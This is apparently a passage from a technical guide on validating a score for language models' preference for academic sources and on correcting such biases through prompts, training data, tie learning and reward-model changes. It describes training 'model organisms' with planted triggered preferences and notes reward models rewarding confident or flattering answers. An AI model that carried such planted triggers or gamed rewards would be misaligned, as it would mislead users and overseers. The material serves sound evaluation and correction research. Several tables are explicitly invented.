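### Testing the score on a model with a known preference

A score has hypothesis validity if it confirms something already known about the concept. The auditor can create a model with a known bias by training it to favour academic sources. That model should score higher than the original, and one trained to favour practitioners should score lower.

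*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives three checks for models with a planted behaviour. The checks are how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether its ordinary output still resembles the original model's. One of the paper's examples is a medical model trained to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women.

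For the academic score, the trigger is the name of a journal. In a hypothetical check, the trained model picks the text with a journal's name in 85 percent of forced choices, but in only 52 percent when the name is hidden. This shows that it learned to favour the name. If it still picked the text 85 percent of the time with the name hidden, it would have learned something else, perhaps a preference for abstracts.

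If a model no longer writes normal answers, its score could reflect general damage rather than the intended bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules about buying cars. The models' chat quality averaged 86 percent of the original model's. Training with direct preference optimisation instead recovered much of the loss.

They also suggest blending the trained model with the original:

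blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

q runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the trained model). An auditor could use q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to make models with weaker preferences. After using a separate label swap to confirm that the preference grows with q, the auditor can check that the score rises too. A score that detects only the fully trained model would miss the milder preferences that ordinary models are more likely to have.

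The speech-model results suggest training the model on one task and scoring it on another. If the auditor trains a model on matched search results and then tests it on more of them, the score may rise only because the model learned the format.

### Checking the consequences of using the score

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a score. Wallach and colleagues warn that using a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text could also block useful answers, such as advice to members of demeaned groups on writing about their own lives. A company that wants a lower academic score could similarly discard good medical evidence or add a manager's quotation to every answer.

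The auditor can look for this harm before anyone changes the model. The model writes five answers to each of 200 questions. For each question, experts compare the accuracy of the least academic answer with that of an answer chosen at random. If the least academic answers are much less accurate, a lower score is a bad target.

### A validation record

Published benchmarks often lack this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Thirty-five percent compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than 10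 percent used complete real-world tasks.

A one-page record lets readers see which checks an auditor made. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive standard for "sufficiently valid", but they want stronger evidence for high-stakes uses and new checks whenever the context changes. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as passing each check, and should write this down before seeing the results.

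The record below is invented. The score passes most of its tests but doesn't predict which sources models cite in full answers, so its uses are limited.

| Item | Plan or pass mark, set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The score measures a preference for academic over equally useful practitioner sources | – |
| Baseline | Equal treatment of matched results, a score of 0 | – |
| Population of prompts | English questions about managing staff, from owners of small firms, in 20 conditions | 30 models tested |
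| Reliability | Scores differ by at most 3 points between full runs and 5 points between rewordings | 2 and 4 points: pass |
| Judge error | Sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.9 for both types of source | Lowest value 0.91: pass |
| Face validity | At least 8 of 10 managers and researchers find the categories reasonable | 9 of 10: pass |
| Content validity | No important type of source missing, and both groups classify at least 90% of sources alike | None missing, 94%: pass |
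| Convergent validity | Rank correlations with label swaps and pool-adjusted citations both have 95% intervals above 0.3 | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.85) and 0.66 (0.38 to 0.83): pass |
| Discriminant validity | Equalising length or evidence quality changes the score by less than 3 points | 1 and 2 points: pass |
| Hypothesis validity | A model trained on another task to favour journals scores at least 15 points above the original | 24 points: pass |
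| Predictive validity | Rank correlation with the academic share of advice in new, full answers has a 95% interval above 0.3 | 0.31 (−0.07 to 0.61): fail |
| Consequential validity | Choosing the least academic answer lowers expert-rated accuracy by no more than 2 points | 1 point: pass |
| Unsupported uses | Predicting the sources in full answers, judging a single answer, or applying the score to other topics, languages or products | – |

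## Using a measure to correct a system

Researchers have tried to reduce source preferences by changing the prompt, the information the model sees, and the training, and they have often lowered the score they were targeting. Fewer of them checked for other effects, though a correction can replace one bias with another or make the answers worse.

### Changing the prompt or the information

Song and colleagues compared three ways of weakening a source preference without retraining. Five models each chose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a retailer the model preferred and one from a retailer it avoided. The first method was a general instruction that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price". The second was a specific counter-claim that the avoided retailer usually sells cheaply. The third was to add the same suitable price to both listings.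 The table shows how often each model picked the preferred retailer's product.

| Model | No change | General instruction | Counter-claim | Same price shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 59.3% |

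The general instruction had little effect, as Khan and colleagues also found when they instructed models not to favour any outlet. The counter-claim lowered the rate by 7 to 23 points. It brought GPT-5.4-nano close to 50 percent, but only by countering one assumption about price with another. If the avoided retailer really is more expensive, the agent may now send users there. The operator also has to know which retailer each model avoids.

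Showing the price lowered the rate by 3 to 28 points. This is the safest of the three changes because it gives the model a fact it needs, but it works only when someone can find that fact. For advice on staff turnover, the equivalent would be to add the firm's size and the outcome to every search result, whether a journal abstract or a manager's account.

Prompts can change some biases much more than others. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had three models each pick ten posts out of 100 from X, Bluesky or Reddit. They used six prompts and ran each combination of model, platform and prompt 100 times, producing 5,400 lists. The models avoided toxic posts when asked to pick informative ones, but tolerated or favoured toxic posts when asked to pick engaging ones.

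The preference for polarising posts was harder to change. It appeared with almost every combination of model and prompt. With the bare instruction "Rank these posts", the selected posts scored 0.21 higher for polarisation than the pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the prompt that asked for controversial posts had a larger effect, at 0.23. Removing all guidance from a prompt therefore doesn't make the selection neutral.

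On X, right-leaning authors wrote 43 percent of the posts in the pool and left-leaning authors 18 percent, with most of the rest unclassified. The models over-represented left-leaning authors, and this largely persisted across prompts. The models saw only the text of each post, so the lean must have come from what the authors wrote about or how they wrote it, and hiding their names and profiles could not have removed it.

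### Changing the training examples

Song and colleagues first created a source preference by training models on invented shops, then ran the experiment in reverse. They repeated it with Amazon, which their three small models already preferred to eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table shows how often the models picked the named shop when two products were equally good.

| Training pairs in which the named shop had the better product | Invented shop | Amazon |
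|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 54–63% |
| 50% (balanced) | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% (reversed) | 25–29% | 18–25% |

Balanced training almost eliminated the preference for Amazon because the shop's name no longer helped to predict the better product. Reversed training overcorrected, so models that had picked Amazon slightly too often then picked its rivals about four times out of five. These results cover only the choice of shop, so they can't show whether the training changed anything else. Training can also fix one fault and leave a related one. Schuster and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of repetition, but most of the source preference remained.

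Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on altered examples to reduce five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To reduce the jargon bias, for example, they took pairs of answers in which neither had much jargon and used GPT-4o to add jargon to the answer people had rejected, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They mixed these pairs with ordinary human comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

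Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. The average alone does not show that disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The original models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

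The design of the examples may have contributed, because jargon appeared only in the worse answer. The reward models could therefore learn that jargon is bad, when the aim was to teach them that it shouldn't matter. This resembles the reversed training with Amazon. Scores on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, stayed about the same, but the researchers did not train a language model with the corrected rewards to see what it would write.

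Training on ties teaches a model more directly that a trait should not matter. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in an unwanted trait, and each answer counts as the better one half the time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that more ordinary comparisons would not remove a bias, because the trait would still predict the preferred answer in the new data and the model would keep using it.

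Some ties have more effect than others. In the simplified models that Moya and colleagues analyse, the strength of a tie's push on the model is proportional to

tanh(m / 2),

where m is the difference between the scores that the model gives the two answers. If m is 0, the model already treats the answers alike and the tie teaches it nothing. For the same difference in the trait, a tie with m = 4 pushes about four times as hard as one with m = 0.5. Choosing ties with large score differences, or with a more expensive estimate of each tie's effect, reduced reliance on unwanted traits about as much as random selection did while using fewer ties. This also held in tests on language models.

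To use ties for source preference, a developer could attribute the same management advice once to a journal and once to a trade magazine. This assumes that the source's reputation should not count.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Bias substitution occurs when training suppresses one bias and pushes the model towards another, correlated bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often miss this substitution because they test the corrected reward model on one set of answers and then use it to train a model that writes different ones.

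In this invented example, a reward model scores three answers about staff turnover by adding up each answer's quality, use of academic citations and jargon. The developer wants to remove the preference for citations.

| Answer | Quality | Academic citation | Jargon | Original reward | Reward without citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
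| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The original reward is highest for A. Without the citation term, it is highest for B, so training would favour answers like B. Academic citation falls from 1.0 to 0.1, as intended, but jargon rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and quality falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

A test with fixed pairs might not reveal the problem. If the answers in each pair differ only in their citations, the corrected reward is the same for both, which is a perfect test result even though none of the pairs include a choice between A and B.

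Reducing the citation term by a smaller amount doesn't help either. A still ranks first if the term keeps at least 89 percent of its original weight, and B ranks first below that. C ranks first only if the developer also reduces the weight on jargon. If the developer removes both terms, the rewards equal the quality scores, and C ranks first with 0.9.

### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing answers from a model trained with the original reward to answers from one trained with the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and at unwanted traits other than the one the correction targets.

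| Change in quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The invented example is a harmful substitution. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a full one because the answers are better overall, even though another bias has changed. In this table, overcorrection means that quality falls while the other unwanted traits stay the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use the word for pushing a preference below the human level.

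Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the trait carried useful information, as when longer answers contain more detail that people need. To find out which, the developer can repeat the training with weaker corrections. If one of them improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the developer has probably chosen the wrong trait to remove.

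The category can also depend on the data used to build the correction. People and automated judges may link length with different qualities, so a length correction fitted to human ratings can produce a different result from one fitted to an automated judge's ratings.

### Why fixed test answers are not enough

Scores on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for training that rewards high-scoring answers but keeps the model close to its starting point. In this kind of training, the ideal result is

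new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β),

where the symbol ∝ means "in proportion to" and β controls how close the new model stays to the starting one. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

The proof uses answers with three normally distributed scores, which here can stand for academic citation, jargon and quality. Each has a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers. If the developer removes a citation term with weight a from the reward, the averages in the trained model's answers change by

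change in jargon = −r × a / β

change in quality = −k × a / β.

Here r is the correlation between citation and jargon in the starting model's answers, and k is the correlation between citation and quality. Suppose that a is 1 and β is 2. In one starting model, r is −0.4 and k is 0.2, so removing the citation term causes a harmful substitution, raising jargon by 0.2 and lowering quality by 0.1. In another starting model, r is 0 and k is −0.2, so the same correction succeeds, leaving jargon unchanged and raising quality by 0.1.

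The fixed test answers, the original reward and the corrected reward are identical in both cases, so every score calculated from them is too. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help tell the cases apart. The researchers construct two more starting models in the same way, one for contaminated success and one for overcorrection. The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It applies to tests that use the same answers whatever the starting model is, as standard reward-model benchmarks do.

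Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the trained models' own answers, if those measurements cover true quality and every relevant unwanted trait. In practice nobody can list every trait, so a developer can conclude at most that no substitution occurred among the traits measured.

Many reward-model benchmarks also miss changes in the scale of the scores, because they check only which of two answers scores higher. If a correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but the effect in the formula above is the same as doubling β. The trained model will stay closer to its starting point, and its behaviour may change for a reason unrelated to the bias. Developers should therefore report the spread of reward scores before and after a correction.

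### What happened when researchers penalised length

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The value of λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers ran the training four times at each of three strengths.

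| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no problems. But the strongest penalty cut accuracy on open questions by 15 points while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. This widened the gap between confidence and accuracy to 43 points, compared with 24 without a penalty. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty was responsible.

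The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent. The cause is less certain than the loss itself. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that short answers leave less room to express doubt and that reward models tend to favour confident answers, but they did not test whether the trained model had come to rely more on confidence. Shorter answers might have reduced accuracy directly and raised confidence slightly as a side effect. The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model.

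A length penalty might also encourage flattery. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A reward for short answers could therefore favour endorsement, although flattery did not change significantly in the length experiment.

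A second experiment tested two published corrections for length on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a question. On general questions, one correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model only has to choose between answers to the same question, and the average correlation among those answers rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. This correction also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5 to 67.9 percent with one reward model. The other correction reduced the correlation among answers to the same general question for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four.

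The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training. For five, there was evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of those, the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. Twelve others improved the trained model's answers but did not measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on quality. Some of the corrections may have worked well, but none of the works reported enough to show that its correction fully succeeded.

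### A procedure for correcting a model

Suppose a company offers an AI adviser to owners of small firms, and academic sources support 70 percent of the claims in its answers. The company should first check that its measure is valid for the behaviour it wants to change. The score in the validation record did not predict which sources appear in full answers, so the company would have to measure those answers directly.

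Deciding whether to correct the system requires a baseline and some evidence that users would benefit. In this example, experienced advisers rely on academic sources for 40 percent of their claims, and owners' independent reviewers find the advisers' answers more useful than the system's. If the gap arises because the system's search queries exclude managers' accounts, rewriting the queries is cheaper than retraining and easier to undo.

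If retraining still seems necessary, the company should list the traits that might change and set a limit for each before it sees any results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. The company can find others by checking which traits rise or fall with academic citation in the current model's answers. For management advice, it should probably add jargon, unstated American assumptions and unnecessary actions to the list.

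The company also needs three separate sets of questions: one for training, one for choosing between versions of the new model and one for the final test. Suppose it trains 20 versions that are equally good and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The version with the best score will, on average, appear about 3.7 points better than it is, by chance. A final test on new questions removes this advantage.

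Before paying for a full training run, the company can have the current model write 64 answers to each question and keep the one that the corrected reward model scores highest. If these answers contain more jargon than those the original reward model scores highest, training will probably increase jargon too. This trial is only a rough guide, because training can produce answers that the current model would almost never write.

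After retraining, the new model should write its own answers to the final-test questions. An automated judge can label them, and fresh human labels for each model can correct the judge's errors. Experts should rate quality without knowing which model wrote each answer. The reward model should not rate quality, because the new model was trained to score highly on it.

The results below are invented, and the samples are large enough that their margins of error are negligible. The first retraining balanced only academic citations, while the second balanced both citations and jargon.

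| Measure | Limit set in advance | Original | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by academic sources | 35–45% | 70% | 41% | 44% |
| Answers with unnecessary jargon | At most 22% | 20% | 33% | 21% |
| Answers that overstate certainty | At most 17% | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| Average unnecessary actions | At most 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Answers that experts rate adequate | At least 80% | 80% | 74% | 83% |

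The first retraining came closest to the advisers' 40 percent, but it was a harmful substitution. The second is the one to release because it met every limit, even though its academic share is further from the baseline.

Real results will have margins of error, so a small test can easily miss a side effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in jargon from 20 to 25 percent, the company needs about 1,100 correctly labelled answers from each model. Testing ten independent traits at a 5 percent significance level also creates a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Before rejecting the new model, the company should therefore retest any trait that seems to have changed, using new questions.

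A correction that worked on one model may fail on the company's next one, because the outcome depends on the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues advise testing a method on at least two starting models from different families. The company should also repeat the full set of measurements whenever it replaces the starting model.

The company can then give the new model to a random 5 percent of users and keep the old one for everyone else. Both models should run at the same time because users' questions change from month to month, and in a before-and-after comparison that change could look like an effect of the new model. Reviewers should read a random sample of answers from each model, including answers to questions on topics that the final test didn't cover.

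Before the release, the company should write down the conditions for reversing the change and name the person who can order the reversal. It might restore the old model if the new one's share of adequate answers is at least 3 points lower, if jargon exceeds its limit in two consecutive samples, or if a reviewer finds a new kind of dangerous advice. It must keep the old model and its settings ready to use. These conditions should apply even if the academic share has reached exactly 40 percent, because the purpose of the correction was to give owners better advice.
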